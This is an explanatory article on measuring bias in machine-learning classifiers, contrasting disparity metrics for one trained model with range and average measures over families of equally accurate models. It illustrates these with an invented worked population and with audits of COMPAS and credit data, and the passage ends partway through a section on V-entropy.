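# Measuring bias across a family of models and in a single trained model

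## One trained model and the family it was chosen from

Banks use machine learning to predict whether a borrower will repay, courts to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again, and employers to predict whether an applicant will do well in a job. Algorithmic fairness is the field that studies how such predictions differ between groups, such as men and women. Its basic tool is the fairness metric, a number that compares a model's predictions for one group with its predictions for another. Most measure a disparity, which is a difference between the groups in some rate or average.

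A bias metric usually describes one trained model. But the developer could often have trained an equally accurate model on the same data whose disparity might have been larger, smaller or in the other direction. Some researchers therefore compute figures that describe a whole family of models rather than a single one, such as the range of disparities among all models of about equal accuracy or the average disparity over many training runs.

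### How training picks one rule

Training starts from examples. Each example describes a person by features, such as income and credit history, and carries a label, which is the outcome to predict. The learning algorithm uses these examples to produce a function that takes a person's features and returns a prediction of the label. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) calls this function a prediction rule. It is also called a hypothesis, classifier or predictor, and here "model" means the same thing.

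A learning algorithm searches only a limited set of rules, called a model class, which the developer chooses beforehand. The class might contain all rules that compare a weighted sum of features with a cutoff, all decision trees up to a certain depth, or every setting of the weights in a particular neural network.

Choosing a model from the class requires a loss, which is a number that measures how bad each guess is. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong guess and 0 for a right one, and its average is the error rate. A textbook chapter on fairness, *Classification*, defines an optimal rule as one with the lowest expected loss over the population. Under the simplest loss, that rule predicts "positive" exactly when the person's features make a positive label more likely than not. Other losses move this cutoff. For example, a lender that loses more on a default than it gains on a good loan should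 require better than even odds of repayment.

The expected loss cannot be computed in practice, because nobody has data on the whole population. Training instead searches the model class for the rule with the lowest average loss on a sample, and the search may miss the minimum. Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017) argue in *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* that the fitted rule will almost certainly be a biased estimate of the true relation between features and outcome. Useful features are missing, the form of the rule is wrong, and the algorithms that grow decision trees never revise an early branch. They suggest treating the fitted rule as an approximation and measuring its accuracy on data not used to fit it.

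### Three disparities of one rule

Write Y for the label and Ŷ for the prediction, each equal to 1 when positive and 0 when negative. Write S for the sensitive attribute, the variable that records a person's group. With two groups, A and B, and always subtracting B's rate from A's, three disparities will do most of the work:

- Demographic disparity is P(Ŷ = 1 | S = A) − P(Ŷ = 1 | S = B), the difference in the share of people who get the positive prediction.
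- The equal opportunity gap is P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, S = A) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, S = B). It compares true positive rates: among people whose label really is positive, the share for whom the model predicts so.
- The accuracy gap is P(Ŷ = Y | S = A) − P(Ŷ = Y | S = B), the difference in the share of correct predictions.

Each metric has known weaknesses. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, make two objections to demographic parity, the requirement that demographic disparity be zero. A lender can meet it by approving qualified applicants in one group and unqualified ones in the other, so long as the percentages match. It also rules out a perfect predictor when the groups repay at different rates. They propose equal opportunity instead, which requires that people who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one, whatever their group. This depends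 heavily on the label, so if the label reflects past injustice, the metric will too. Berk and colleagues report that few people use the accuracy gap because it treats very different mistakes as equal, such as wrongly detaining someone and wrongly releasing someone.

Metrics can also give conflicting results for the same model. Berk and colleagues give a made-up example of an algorithm that predicts whether 1,000 women and 1,500 men will succeed or fail on parole. For both groups, its predictions are right for 60% of people, and it correctly flags 60% of those who go on to fail. Those measures show no disparity. Yet when it predicts success, it is wrong 57% of the time for men and 40% for women. The men's figures differ from the women's only because twice as many men as women fail. This illustrates a general theorem that if groups have different rates of the outcome and prediction is imperfect,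 no rule can equalise both the error rates and the reliability of its predictions.

Computing any of the three disparities requires only each person's label, group and prediction. Hardt, Price and Srebro call such measures oblivious. An outside auditor can therefore compute an equal opportunity gap without seeing the features or the code. However, these data contain no information about the other rules the developer might have picked.

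### A worked population

An invented population of 200 people, 100 in group A and 100 in group B, illustrates this. Each person has two features, u and v, which are each 0 or 1, and each of the four combinations occurs in 25 people from each group. In group A, the label depends only on u. It is positive for 80% of the people with u = 1 and 20% of the people with u = 0. In group B, the label depends only on v, with the same percentages.

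| Features | Positive labels in A (of 25) | Positive labels in B (of 25) | Both groups (of 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| u = 1, v = 1 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| u = 1, v = 0 | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| u = 0, v = 1 | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| u = 0, v = 0 | 5 | 5 | 10 |

Fifty people in each group have a positive label. The groups are the same size, so their rates of the outcome are equal and the theorem about unequal rates doesn't apply. Every row holds as many As as Bs, so neither feature is a proxy for a person's group, in the way that a postcode can stand in for race.

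Suppose a developer trains a model that may use u and v but not the group. Three rules it might learn are "predict u" (positive when u = 1), "predict v" (positive when v = 1), and "u and v" (positive only when both are 1).

In group A, "predict u" is correct for 80 of 100 people, 40 of the 50 it predicts positive and 40 of the 50 it predicts negative. In group B, u is unrelated to the label, so the rule does no better than chance and is correct for 25 of the 50 people in each category. "Predict v" gives the same results with the groups swapped. In each group, "u and v" predicts positive for 25 people, 20 of them correctly, and negative for 75, 45 of them correctly.

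| Rule | Positive predictions, A / B | True positive rate, A / B | Accuracy, A / B | Demographic disparity | Equal opportunity gap | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| predict u | 50% / 50% | 80% / 50% | 80% / 50% | 0 | +30 points | +30 points |
| predict v | 50% / 50% | 50% / 80% | 50% / 80% | 0 | −30 points | −30 points |
| u and v | 25% / 25% | 40% / 40% | 65% / 65% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each rule is right for 130 of the 200 people in the population, or 65%, so a developer who compared the rules on accuracy alone would have no reason to prefer any of them. But the rules differ in how many of their 70 errors fall in each group. "Predict u" is wrong for 20 people in group A and 50 in group B, "predict v" is wrong for 50 in group A and 20 in group B, and "u and v" is wrong for 35 in each.

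Two binary features allow sixteen rules, and none is more than 65% accurate. One more rule, "u or v", reaches 65% and approves 75% of each group. Its three disparities are all zero, like those of "u and v", but someone with a positive label has a 90% chance of approval under "u or v" and a 40% chance under "u and v". The disparities don't reflect this gap because they measure only differences between groups, not the rates the groups share.

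The four-way tie comes from the two middle rows of the first table, where exactly half the people have a positive label once the groups are pooled. Guessing "positive" or "negative" in either row produces the same number of errors. If the developer counted false positives as even slightly worse than false negatives, "u and v" alone would have the lowest loss. So a choice about the loss, made for business reasons, could determine how fair the chosen model is without anyone having considered fairness.

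### Equally good models, from Breiman onward

Multiplicity means that several models have similar accuracy but predict differently for individuals or groups. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, named it the Rashomon Effect, after the Japanese film in which witnesses give very different accounts of the same incident. His simplest example is a regression that may use any five of 30 variables. There are about 140,000 ways to choose the five, and usually many of the resulting equations come within 1% of the lowest error. He also found that removing a random 2 or 3% of the training data could produce a quite different decision tree with almost the same test error. When he trained one small neural network 100 times from different random starting weights, he got 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error.

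Breiman's complaint was that each equation gives a different account of which variables matter, and the data cannot settle which account is true. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) restates this complaint, arguing that if many different models are equally good, nobody can work out which of them generated the data.

Later work examined predictions for individual people rather than the models' equations. In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, Marx and colleagues studied competing models that give the same person conflicting predictions. They built tools to compute exactly how much linear models conflict, and applied them to predicting reoffending. Such conflicts need not show up in any group statistic. In the worked population, "u and v" and "u or v" give different predictions for 100 of the 200 people but have identical disparities.

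*Model Multiplicity* (Black, Raghavan and Barocas, 2022) brought together earlier work on multiplicity, and *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025), a review of the field, gives it "a special place" in the modern literature. The 2022 paper separates procedural multiplicity, where equally accurate models work differently inside, from predictive multiplicity, where their predictions differ too. It also separates effects on individuals from aggregate effects, such as a change in a group's selection rate. Almost any decision in development can produce multiplicity, including the choice of features, training examples, model class and random seed. Black, Raghavan and Barocas warn that, for fairness, a developer who selects on accuracy alone may end up with "an arbitrarily bad pick" among the equally accurate models.

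Black, Raghavan and Barocas prove that as models approach the lowest error any rule could achieve, they must also approach one another. The proof excludes people whose outcome is a coin flip given their features. The two middle rows of the worked population consist of such people, which is why its four best rules can tie exactly. Exact ties are seldom found in real data, where multiplicity arises because models are still far from the lowest possible error. The more flexible model classes that reduce this error also respond more to accidents of the training run, so Black, Raghavan and Barocas expect more accurate models to show more multiplicity in practice, at least for now.

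The choice among equally accurate models can affect groups more when the models make more errors. In *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) dispute the unstated assumption that each prediction problem has a single correct model, and they point out that the same error rate can be distributed across a population in many ways. For example, two models can each be 80% accurate while only one of them selects men and women at very different rates. They also acknowledge that if a model makes few errors and still has a large disparity, equally accurate alternatives can remove only part of it.

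### Dataset, model, family

A researcher can therefore measure bias in the data, in one model trained on them, or in a family of models.

The data come first and are the easiest to check. *Amazon SageMaker Clarify* (Hardt, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes a commercial tool that checks data before any training. It reports the imbalance in group sizes and the difference in positive label rates, among other things. It can also control for another variable. The stock example is graduate admission at Berkeley, where men got in at a higher rate overall although women did better department by department, because women had applied more to the departments that rejected most applicants. Checks like these can stop a bad project early, but *DispaRisk* (Vasquez, Domeniconi and Rangwala, 2024) points out that they don't account for the kind of model that someone will go on to train. In the worked population,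 the difference in label rates is zero whether the developer deploys the even-handed "u and v" or "predict u", which has a gap of 30 points.

A single-model metric detects that gap. Clarify computes the differences in positive predictions, accuracy and recall (the true positive rate) after a model is trained, and keeps computing them on live data after launch. The user sets an acceptable range for a metric, and the tool compares it with a 95% confidence interval around the latest value, so that a few unusual cases don't trigger an alarm.

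The single-model metric is most useful here because it measures the system that affects people. If a lender uses "predict u", applicants in group B get the wrong answer half the time, and better rules that the lender never deployed don't help them. Berk and colleagues similarly say that focusing on the fitted rule suits policy, since its performance is what matters. But Vasquez and colleagues note that such metrics come late in development and depend on the particular model, so they may be of little use in predicting the bias of the next one.

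Measuring more models does not by itself remove that limit. Biswas and Rajan (2020), in *Do the Machine Learning Models on a Crowd Sourced Platform Exhibit Bias?*, collected 40 models from Kaggle, a site where people share solutions to data problems. They took eight models for each of five datasets and scored each model on seven fairness metrics. This repeats a single-model measurement forty times, which is a good way to learn about those forty models. The eight models for a given dataset do form a family of sorts, but the researchers selected them for popularity among Kaggle users and an accuracy of at least 65%. The range of their disparities would therefore describe popular code, and a bank could not use it to learn what other models it could have trained. The study does include a small family-level summary, since Biswas and Rajan ran each experiment ten times and reported the mean.

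A family-level measure needs a stated set of models and a rule for summarising them. In *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021) use every model in a class whose average loss stays within a chosen limit, the loss tolerance, and search that set for the smallest and largest disparity. Vasquez and colleagues start with the whole model class and judge its best member by V-entropy, the lowest expected log loss that any model in the class achieves. Other researchers retrain one kind of model many times and report the average or the spread.

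The summary rules can give very different numbers for one set of models. Here is the accuracy gap, summarised over "predict u", "predict v" and "u and v":

| Summary rule | Accuracy gap | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum and maximum | −30 to +30 points | How far could the choice of rule have shifted errors towards either group? |
| Smallest absolute value | 0 | Was there an equally accurate rule with less disparity? |
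| Best-in-class | Undetermined | What disparity does the most accurate rule have? |
| Average | 0 | Does the family lean towards one group? |
| Average absolute value | 20 points | How large a gap would a developer expect from a blind pick? |

The best-in-class row has no single value because all three rules are equally accurate but have different gaps. Choosing one value requires a tie-break or a finer loss.

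The average of zero can mislead because it comes from two rules with large gaps in opposite directions, and a lender that deployed either one would treat one group much worse than the other. Both averages also assume that training is equally likely to produce each rule, which would have to be checked against the training procedure. The averages depend on which rules are counted, so adding "u or v" to the set lowers the average absolute gap from 20 points to 15, but the minimum and maximum don't change.

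The choice of metric matters as much for a family as for a single model. Demographic disparity would be zero in every row of the table, including the best-in-class row, because each of the three rules approves equal shares of A and B.

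## The range of disparity among equally accurate models

All sixteen rules that u and v allow in the worked population have a demographic disparity of zero, because each combination of features is equally common in both groups. Groups in real data rarely match this way, but their features still limit how large the demographic disparity can be. A researcher can compute that limit before training a model.

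### The ceiling when accuracy does not matter

A rule that predicts yes or no amounts to a list of the feature combinations it approves. Its demographic disparity is the share of group A on that list minus the share of group B. The largest possible value comes from listing every combination that is more common in A than in B, and nothing else. That value is the total variation distance between the groups' feature distributions:

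½ × the sum, over all feature combinations x, of |P(x | S = A) − P(x | S = B)|

The distance is 0 if both groups have the same mix of features and 1 if no combination of features occurs in both. Suppose the only feature is whether someone lives in a city, and 60% of group A and 45% of group B do. Then the distance is 0.15, and no rule can have a demographic disparity larger than 15 percentage points.

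A developer's model class may not contain the rule that reaches this ceiling. Within a class, the maximum depends on how well its members can guess a person's group. Take any rule and read "approve" as "guess A" and "reject" as "guess B". The balanced error rate is the average of the two groups' error rates at this guessing task, and a line of algebra gives

demographic disparity = 1 − 2 × balanced error rate.

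If the best guesser of group membership in the class has a balanced error rate of 40%, the largest disparity of any rule in the class is 20 points. For disparities in the other direction, "approve" counts as a guess of group B.

Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2015), in *Certifying and Removing Disparate Impact*, turned this link into a test. They used the 80% rule of US employment regulators, which compares two groups' selection rates as a ratio. They showed that a decision rule with disparate impact yields a fairly good predictor of the group. They therefore certify a dataset as safe if an algorithm built to minimise the balanced error rate cannot predict the group from it. In their experiments, none of three classifiers showed disparate impact on the certified datasets. The certificate is a family-level measure that doesn't use the label.

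Switching from a difference to a ratio weakens the guarantee. If a rule approves 2% of group A and 1% of group B, its disparity is one point and its balanced error rate is 49.5%. Both figures look harmless, but B's selection rate is half of A's. *The cost of fairness in classification* (2017) proves this in general, showing that however strict the ratio test is, some rule fails it with a balanced error rate of exactly one half. The proof uses a rule that approves nobody. If a classifier's false positive and false negative rates are known, the test can still rule out disparate impact for that classifier.

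A ceiling on one metric does not limit another. The total variation distance in the worked population is 0, yet "predict u" has an accuracy gap of 30 points. To bound the equal opportunity gap, a researcher has to compare the two groups' features among people with positive labels only. In group A, those 50 people divide 40%, 40%, 10% and 10% among the four rows of the population table. In group B, they divide 40%, 10%, 40% and 10%. The distance between these distributions is 30 points, the size of the equal opportunity gap that "predict u" and "predict v" have in opposite directions. Unlike the ceiling on demographic disparity, this one can't be calculated without labels.

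### What an accuracy limit rules out

These ceilings are often too high to be informative because they allow for rules that no one would deploy, such as one that guesses a person's group and ignores whether the person will repay. A limit on errors excludes such rules. *Fundamental Limits in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* observes that the groups' sizes and rates of positive labels limit which combinations of accuracy and demographic disparity are possible.

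In any group, the share of people a model approves can differ from the share with positive labels by at most the model's error rate in that group. Suppose two groups are the same size, and 60% of group A and 40% of group B have positive labels. A perfect model has a demographic disparity of 20 points. A model that is wrong for 5% of all people could make all its mistakes in one group, where its error rate would be 10%, so its disparity must lie between 10 and 30 points.

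A similar limit applies to how much two good models can differ. *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets* (Langlade, Ferry and colleagues, 2025) cites a bound by Marx and colleagues that the share of people on whom a good model disagrees with the best one is at most twice the best model's error rate, plus the tolerance. Two equally accurate models can disagree on up to 20% of people if each has a 10% error rate, and on up to half if each has a 25% error rate. "Predict u" and "predict v" are each wrong for 35% of people and disagree on 50%, within the limit of 70%.

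Both limits hold for any features and any model class, so they can't establish whether a particular class contains a model near either limit. Finding out requires searching that class.

### How FaiRS finds the extremes

The method of Coston and colleagues, which they call FaiRS (Fairness in the Rashomon Set), searches for the ends of the range directly. It treats a model f as a score between 0 and 1 and solves

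minimise disparity(f) over all f in the class, subject to loss(f) ≤ ε.

Here disparity(f) is the difference in average scores between two groups, either over everyone or only over people with a positive or a negative label. Minimising −disparity(f) instead gives the maximum disparity, and a variant of the problem minimises the absolute value. The loss tolerance ε is usually set a small percentage above the average loss of a benchmark, such as a credit score already in use. An auditor needs only the benchmark's average loss, not its predictions for individuals.

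Most earlier methods for training fair models fix an acceptable disparity and minimise the loss. Coston and colleagues instead fix an acceptable loss and minimise the disparity, because they expect a lender to find it easier to name a tolerable default rate than a tolerable difference in credit scores between groups.

The search has four ingredients.

- **Randomised models.** The method allows a mixture, which picks one of several models at random each time it makes a prediction. The loss and disparity of a mixture are weighted averages of those of its members, so the search can reach points between models. For example, a coin flip between "predict u" and "predict v" is still wrong 35% of the time, but its equal opportunity gap is zero.
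- **Thresholding.** The method replaces each score with a series of yes-or-no answers to whether the score clears a cutoff. With cutoffs at 1/40, 2/40 and so on up to 1, a score of 0.6 clears 24 of 40, so the average answer recovers the score. The loss divides among the cutoffs in the same way. This rounding can alter a difference in average scores by at most 0.05.
- **A Lagrangian.** The hard limit on loss becomes a price, λ, and the quantity to minimise becomes disparity + λ × (loss − ε). At a fixed price, each training example gets a weight that combines its effect on the disparity with its effect on the loss. Finding the best model is then an ordinary weighted classification problem.
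- **Exponentiated gradient.** This algorithm finds the right price by trial. It fits a model at the current price, raises the price if the loss is over the limit, lowers it if not, and repeats, for up to 500 rounds in the experiments. The name comes from the formula for the price, which uses the exponential of the accumulated violations.

The answer is a mixture of all the models fitted along the way, which would be awkward to store or explain, so a small linear program finally reduces it to a mixture of at most two. Coston and colleagues also bound the answer's error on new data and adapt the method to lending, where repayment is known only for approved borrowers.

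The worked population is small enough to solve by hand for the lowest equal opportunity gap, A minus B. Approving the row with u = 1 and v = 0 raises the gap by 30 points, and approving the row with u = 0 and v = 1 lowers it by 30 points. Neither changes the number of errors. The other two rows don't affect the gap, but approving the row where both features are 1 avoids 30 errors, and approving the row where both are 0 adds 30. With any positive penalty on errors, the best rule is therefore to approve the two rows with v = 1, which is "predict v". Maximising the gap instead gives "predict u". The range is −30 to +30 points for both the equal opportunity gap and the accuracy gap. A looser tolerance would not widen it, because no rule can produce a gap larger than 30 points in either direction.

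### The COMPAS audit

COMPAS is a proprietary risk score, developed by Northpointe (now Equivant), that estimates how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. Coston and colleagues audited it using ProPublica's published records on 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida. They searched logistic regressions on a defendant's age and number of prior offences, along with squares and products of these, and accepted any model whose training loss was within 1% of COMPAS's. They used half the records for the search and measured the disparities on the other half.

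| Difference in average score | Defendants | Minimum | Maximum | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black minus white | All | −0.060 | 0.120 | 0.194 |
| Black minus white | Reoffended | 0.049 | 0.125 | 0.156 |
| Black minus white | Did not reoffend | 0.044 | 0.117 | 0.174 |
| Under 25 minus older | All | −0.296 | 0.433 | 0.173 |
| Under 25 minus older | Reoffended | −0.207 | 0.260 | 0.101 |
| Under 25 minus older | Did not reoffend | −0.040 | 0.329 | 0.200 |

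The range for race over all defendants includes zero, so a model with about the same loss as COMPAS could give black and white defendants equal average scores, and another could give white defendants higher ones. COMPAS's difference of 0.194 is well above the range's maximum, and the standard errors are too small to explain the gap. A model can evidently be as accurate as COMPAS without so large a disparity.

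Among defendants with the same outcome, the minimum disparity is above zero, so every model in the set gives black defendants higher average scores than white defendants. Coston and colleagues conclude that it may be impossible to remove these disparities without losing accuracy, although COMPAS could still reduce them by more than half. They describe the result for people who did not reoffend as a higher false positive rate, but they measured average scores. If a court acts only on scores above some cutoff, its false positive rate depends on that cutoff.

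COMPAS may also lie outside the class searched, since it uses up to 137 features, most of which ProPublica did not have. The results for race nearly prove that it does, because its disparity exceeds the maximum for the set, which no member could do apart from sampling error. This barely weakens the claim that a less disparate alternative exists, since a simple model with similar loss is an alternative whatever features COMPAS uses. The claim that some disparity is unavoidable is less secure, because it covers only logistic regressions on age and prior offences, and a model with more features might have less disparity. The data also leave out defendants who stayed in prison.

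For age, by contrast, COMPAS falls inside all three ranges, so comparable models could have the same disparities. The ranges are very wide, probably because age is one of the features, so a model can raise or lower young people's scores directly. All three minimums are below zero, but the one for people who did not reoffend has a standard error of 0.038, about as large as the estimate.

The range of disparities is wide partly because the benchmark, COMPAS, is easy to match. On the test data, COMPAS had a loss of 0.102, compared with 0.095 for the model with the lowest black-white difference over all defendants and 0.067 for the model with the highest. The low-disparity model's loss was thus about 40% higher than the high-disparity model's. An auditor who had set the tolerance at 1% above the best logistic regression, rather than 1% above COMPAS, would probably have excluded the low-disparity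 model.

The possible reduction in disparity also depends on how much extra loss is tolerated. In a smaller experiment on violent crime rates in 1,994 US communities, the linear regression with the lowest loss predicted rates that differed by 0.339, on a rescaled measure, between mostly white and mostly non-white communities. FaiRS reduced the difference to 0.299 with a 1% tolerance and to 0.266 with a 10% tolerance, so the 1% tolerance gave more than half of the reduction that the 10% tolerance did.

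### Exact search

Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024), in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, object to the randomised models that FaiRS returns. A lender could hardly deploy one, because a rejected applicant might be approved by applying again. They search for a single linear classifier instead.

Their method is a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. Each applicant gets a variable that is 1 if the classifier is wrong about them and 0 if not, so the program counts errors exactly, whereas FaiRS used a smooth substitute for errors in its COMPAS audit. As the solver runs, it keeps the best model found so far and a proven lower limit on the disparity any model in the class could have. When the model's disparity equals that limit, the model is proven optimal. The search can end in what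 Gillis and colleagues call discovery, a model with less disparity, or refutation, a proof that the class contains no such model for that dataset.

They also define "good" more strictly, because two models with equal accuracy can differ in profit. An alternative's false negative and false positive rates must both be no higher than the baseline's.

This stricter definition changes the answer in the worked population. "Predict u" wrongly rejects 35% of people with positive labels and wrongly approves 35% of people with negative ones. "U and v" is just as accurate and has no equal opportunity gap, but it no longer qualifies because it wrongly rejects 60% of people with positive labels. "U or v" doesn't qualify either, because its false positive rate is too high. Only "predict v" qualifies, and its gap is just as large in the other direction, so the exact search would find no better alternative.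 Under the same two limits, FaiRS could offer a coin flip between "predict u" and "predict v", which has the required error rates and no gap.

Gillis and colleagues ran 18 audits covering three public datasets, two kinds of baseline model and three deployment conditions, such as a change in the repayment rate. Fourteen of the searches reached a certified optimum within an hour. All 18 found a model with a smaller gap in false negative rates than the baseline, although on one dataset the alternatives to a random forest required somewhat looser error limits. In one audit, of credit data from FICO, the gap between applicants with short and longer credit histories fell from 13.9 to 3.3 percentage points. The solver had not finished, so a smaller gap may have been possible.

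The improvements held on separate test data in 15 of the 18 cases. An exact search can overfit its sample, so some results on the German credit data look suspicious. On that dataset's audit sample of about 200 people, each described by 56 features, the baseline logistic regression wrongly rejected 36.2% of good borrowers, while the alternative wrongly rejected none.

Langlade and colleagues use the same kind of optimisation to find both ends of the range. They argue that earlier searches underestimated the range because they used smooth substitutes for the error rate. One of their model classes is scoring systems, which add up whole-number points for a person's features and compare the total with a threshold. The table gives their results for demographic disparity in predicting credit card default in Taiwan. Negative values mean that the model predicts default more often for women than for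 men. The tolerance is a percentage of the gap between the best model's error rate and the error rate from always guessing the more common label.

| Features allowed | 1% tolerance | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 15 | −0.160 to 0.059 | −0.185 to 0.077 | −0.215 to 0.120 | −0.236 to 0.137 |
| Up to 9 | none accurate enough | −0.098 to −0.017 | −0.124 to −0.009 | −0.176 to 0.053 |

With at most nine features and a tolerance of 10% or less, both ends of the range are negative. Langlade and colleagues conclude that a higher rate of predicted default for women is then "certifiably inevitable". The certificate is exact for each training sample, but each sample had only 500 of the roughly 30,000 clients, and the figures are averages over five samples. At the 5% tolerance, the maximum averaged −0.017 with a standard deviation of 0.110. Five numbers with that average and spread must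 include at least one positive number, so in at least one sample the search found an accurate scoring system that predicted default more often for men.

The second class of models is decision diagrams, which resemble decision trees except that branches can merge. On the same samples, disparity ranged from −0.279 to 0.193 even with the 1% tolerance.

They also studied COMPAS data. When a scoring system could use only five features, the lowest disparity within the 20% tolerance was 18.7 points, so every such model predicted reoffending more often for African-American defendants than for everyone else. FaiRS had found a minimum of −0.060 in data from the same source. The two figures are compatible because they describe different model classes, tolerances and comparison groups, and one concerns yes-or-no predictions while the other concerns average scores. Because of these differences, it would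 be misleading to quote either figure as "the" minimum for COMPAS data.

### Sampling the set

An optimiser finds only the smallest and largest disparities. To see how disparities are spread between them, a researcher can list every good model or draw some at random. *Efficient Exploration of the Rashomon Set of Rule Set Models* (Ciaperoni, Xiao and Gionis, 2024) does both for rule sets, which predict a positive outcome for anyone who meets at least one of several "if" conditions.

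The listing algorithm builds rule sets one condition at a time. An extra condition can add false positives but never remove any, so once a partial rule set has too many, the algorithm discards it and every rule set that extends it. When there are many good rule sets, listing them all still takes too long. The sampling algorithm therefore divides the space of rule sets at random into small cells and lists the good rule sets in only one cell, which gives every good rule set a nearly equal chance of being selected.

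A case study of COMPAS data listed all 1,409 good rule sets and measured four disparities between men and women in each. It then checked how well samples of 10%, 20% and 40% reproduced the results. Even the smallest sample gave accurate estimates of the median, the quartiles and the maximum. The estimate of the minimum was the least reliable. A sample's minimum can never be lower than the true one, and if a single rule set has the lowest disparity, a 10% sample has a one in ten chance of including it.

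That is a drawback for anyone looking for the least discriminatory model, since they need the minimum. But when Ciaperoni and colleagues pursued a looser goal, finding the best-performing rule set among the quarter with the lowest disparity, a 10% sample did almost as well as the full list. For demographic disparity, they found no significant difference.

### Every possible assignment of predictions

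*Be Intentional About Fairness!* (Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues, 2025) has the widest search. It counts any assignment of yes-or-no predictions to the N people in a dataset as a model, without restricting the search to a model class, which gives 2^N models.

The analysis starts from the best possible rule, which predicts "positive" for everyone whose probability p of a positive label is above one half. It describes every other model by a flip vector, which lists the people whose predictions that model reverses. Reversing one person's prediction lowers the expected number of correct predictions by |2p − 1|, which is zero when p is one half and close to 1 when p is near 0 or 1. A model is good if the sum of these reductions, divided by the total number of people N, is within the tolerance.

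Finding the fairest good model is then a knapsack problem, in which each flipped prediction reduces both accuracy and disparity by some amount, and the total loss of accuracy must stay under a limit. Knapsack problems are hard in general. For demographic disparity, though, all useful flips within a group reduce the disparity equally, so the best method is to start with the flips in each group that reduce accuracy least. This is fast even for very large datasets. For gaps in true or false positive rates, a similar method comes very close to the optimum.

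Dai and colleagues estimated p with logistic regression on three standard datasets and computed the tolerance at which demographic disparity vanishes. That tolerance was less than half a percentage point of accuracy in the German credit data (1,000 people) and a health dataset (184,308 people), and slightly more than two points in the Adult income data (46,443 people).

They compared these optimal models with random draws from the same set and found the random ones far less fair. The worked population shows why. When p is computed from u and v alone, flipping the decision for any of the 100 people in the two middle rows doesn't change the accuracy, so 2 to the power 100 models share the best accuracy of 65%. One of them approves all 50 As and none of the 50 Bs in those rows, for a demographic disparity of 50 points. But in a random draw each of these people has an even chance of approval,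 so the effects mostly cancel, and about 95% of draws have a disparity within 10 points of zero. With a large dataset, the effects cancel more completely and disparity hardly varies between random draws.

Random search helped in some cases. In the German data, with a tolerance of two points, taking the fairest of 40 draws could cut demographic disparity by 46%. In the health data, drawing from the full set achieved little. Logistic regressions trained with different settings did better there, even though they are a far smaller family.

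Even a small tolerance admits models that change many individual outcomes. With a tolerance of two points, an average model in the set reverses 12% of the best rule's predictions in the German data, 7% in Adult and 5% in the health data. The fairest model can also distribute the reversals unevenly. In the German data, the model that eliminates demographic disparity reverses predictions for 11.6% of women and 3.3% of men, compared with 6.2% and 5.1% in random draws. Women are the smaller group, so each reversal changes their average more.

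### Whether anyone would train the extreme model

The methods differ in which models they search and in what they count as good.

| Work | Models searched | Requirement for a good model |
|---|---|---|
| Coston and colleagues, COMPAS audit | Mixtures of logistic regressions | Loss within 1% of COMPAS's |
| Gillis and colleagues | Linear classifiers | False positive and false negative rates no higher than the baseline's, sometimes with slack |
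| Langlade and colleagues | Scoring systems, decision diagrams | Error at most 1 to 20% of the way from the best model to guessing the more common label |
| Ciaperoni and colleagues | Rule sets | Error plus a penalty per rule below a fixed limit |
| Dai and colleagues | Any assignment of predictions | Accuracy at most a set number of points below the best possible |

Even "within 1%" has several meanings. Suppose the best model has an error rate of 20% and always guessing the more common label has an error rate of 30%. A limit of 1% above the best model's error allows an error rate of 20.2%, Langlade and colleagues' definition allows 20.1%, and one percentage point of accuracy allows 21%. The penalty in the rule-set study allows a larger difference: at its usual setting of 0.1 per rule, a rule set with one fewer rule can have an error rate 10 percentage points higher and still count as equally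 good.

The models at the ends of the range also come from a different procedure than the one developers use. Ordinary training lowers the loss without pushing the disparity towards either extreme. The searches push the disparity as far as the loss limit allows. To do so, they need to know each person's group, which a developer may not have or may not be permitted to use. FaiRS can return a mixture that no lender would deploy, and an exact solver can take an hour to find a combination of weights that a standard training algorithm would pass over. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that supervised learning may be unable to find some of their models.

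A wide range is therefore good evidence that equally accurate models can differ in disparity, but weak evidence about the disparity a developer would get without searching among them. In the example population, the model with a disparity of 50 points treats people with identical features differently according to their group. A developer who trains only on u and v can reach just four of the 2^100 best models, and all four have a demographic disparity of zero.

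## The uncertainty gap of the best model in a class

Since developers train for low loss, a researcher who wants to describe the models developers actually get can start from the best model in a class instead of the extremes. Vasquez and colleagues take this approach in DispaRisk. They train a model to predict the label as well as its class allows, then measure the uncertainty gap, which is the difference in the model's average log loss between two groups.

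Log loss applies to models that give probabilities rather than yes-or-no answers. A person's log loss, in bits, is −log₂ of the probability that the model gave to their actual label. It is 1 bit if the model gave that label a probability of 50%, 0.32 bits at 80% and 2.32 bits at 20%. A confident mistake therefore has a much higher loss than an even guess.

### Entropy with a limit on the predictor

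Shannon's conditional entropy measures how uncertain a label remains once the features are known. It is the lowest expected log loss that any predictor could achieve. But it depends only on the data, so it is the same whether a developer fits a linear model or trains a large neural network.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate the problem with encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. In Shannon's theory, the encrypted text is as informative about the opponent's plans as the plain text, because unlimited computation would break the code. A reader who can't break it learns almost nothing. Xu and colleagues therefore consider only the predictors in a class V:

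H_V(Y | X) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f[x](y)]

Here f[x](y) is the probability that predictor f gives label y for a person with features x, E is the average over the population, and inf (the infimum) is the lowest value that the loss reaches or gets arbitrarily close to. This quantity, the V-entropy, equals Shannon's entropy if V contains every possible predictor, and a smaller class can only raise it. The definition's one technical condition is that a predictor must be free to ignore the features. Otherwise, the best predictor could do worse with the features than without them.

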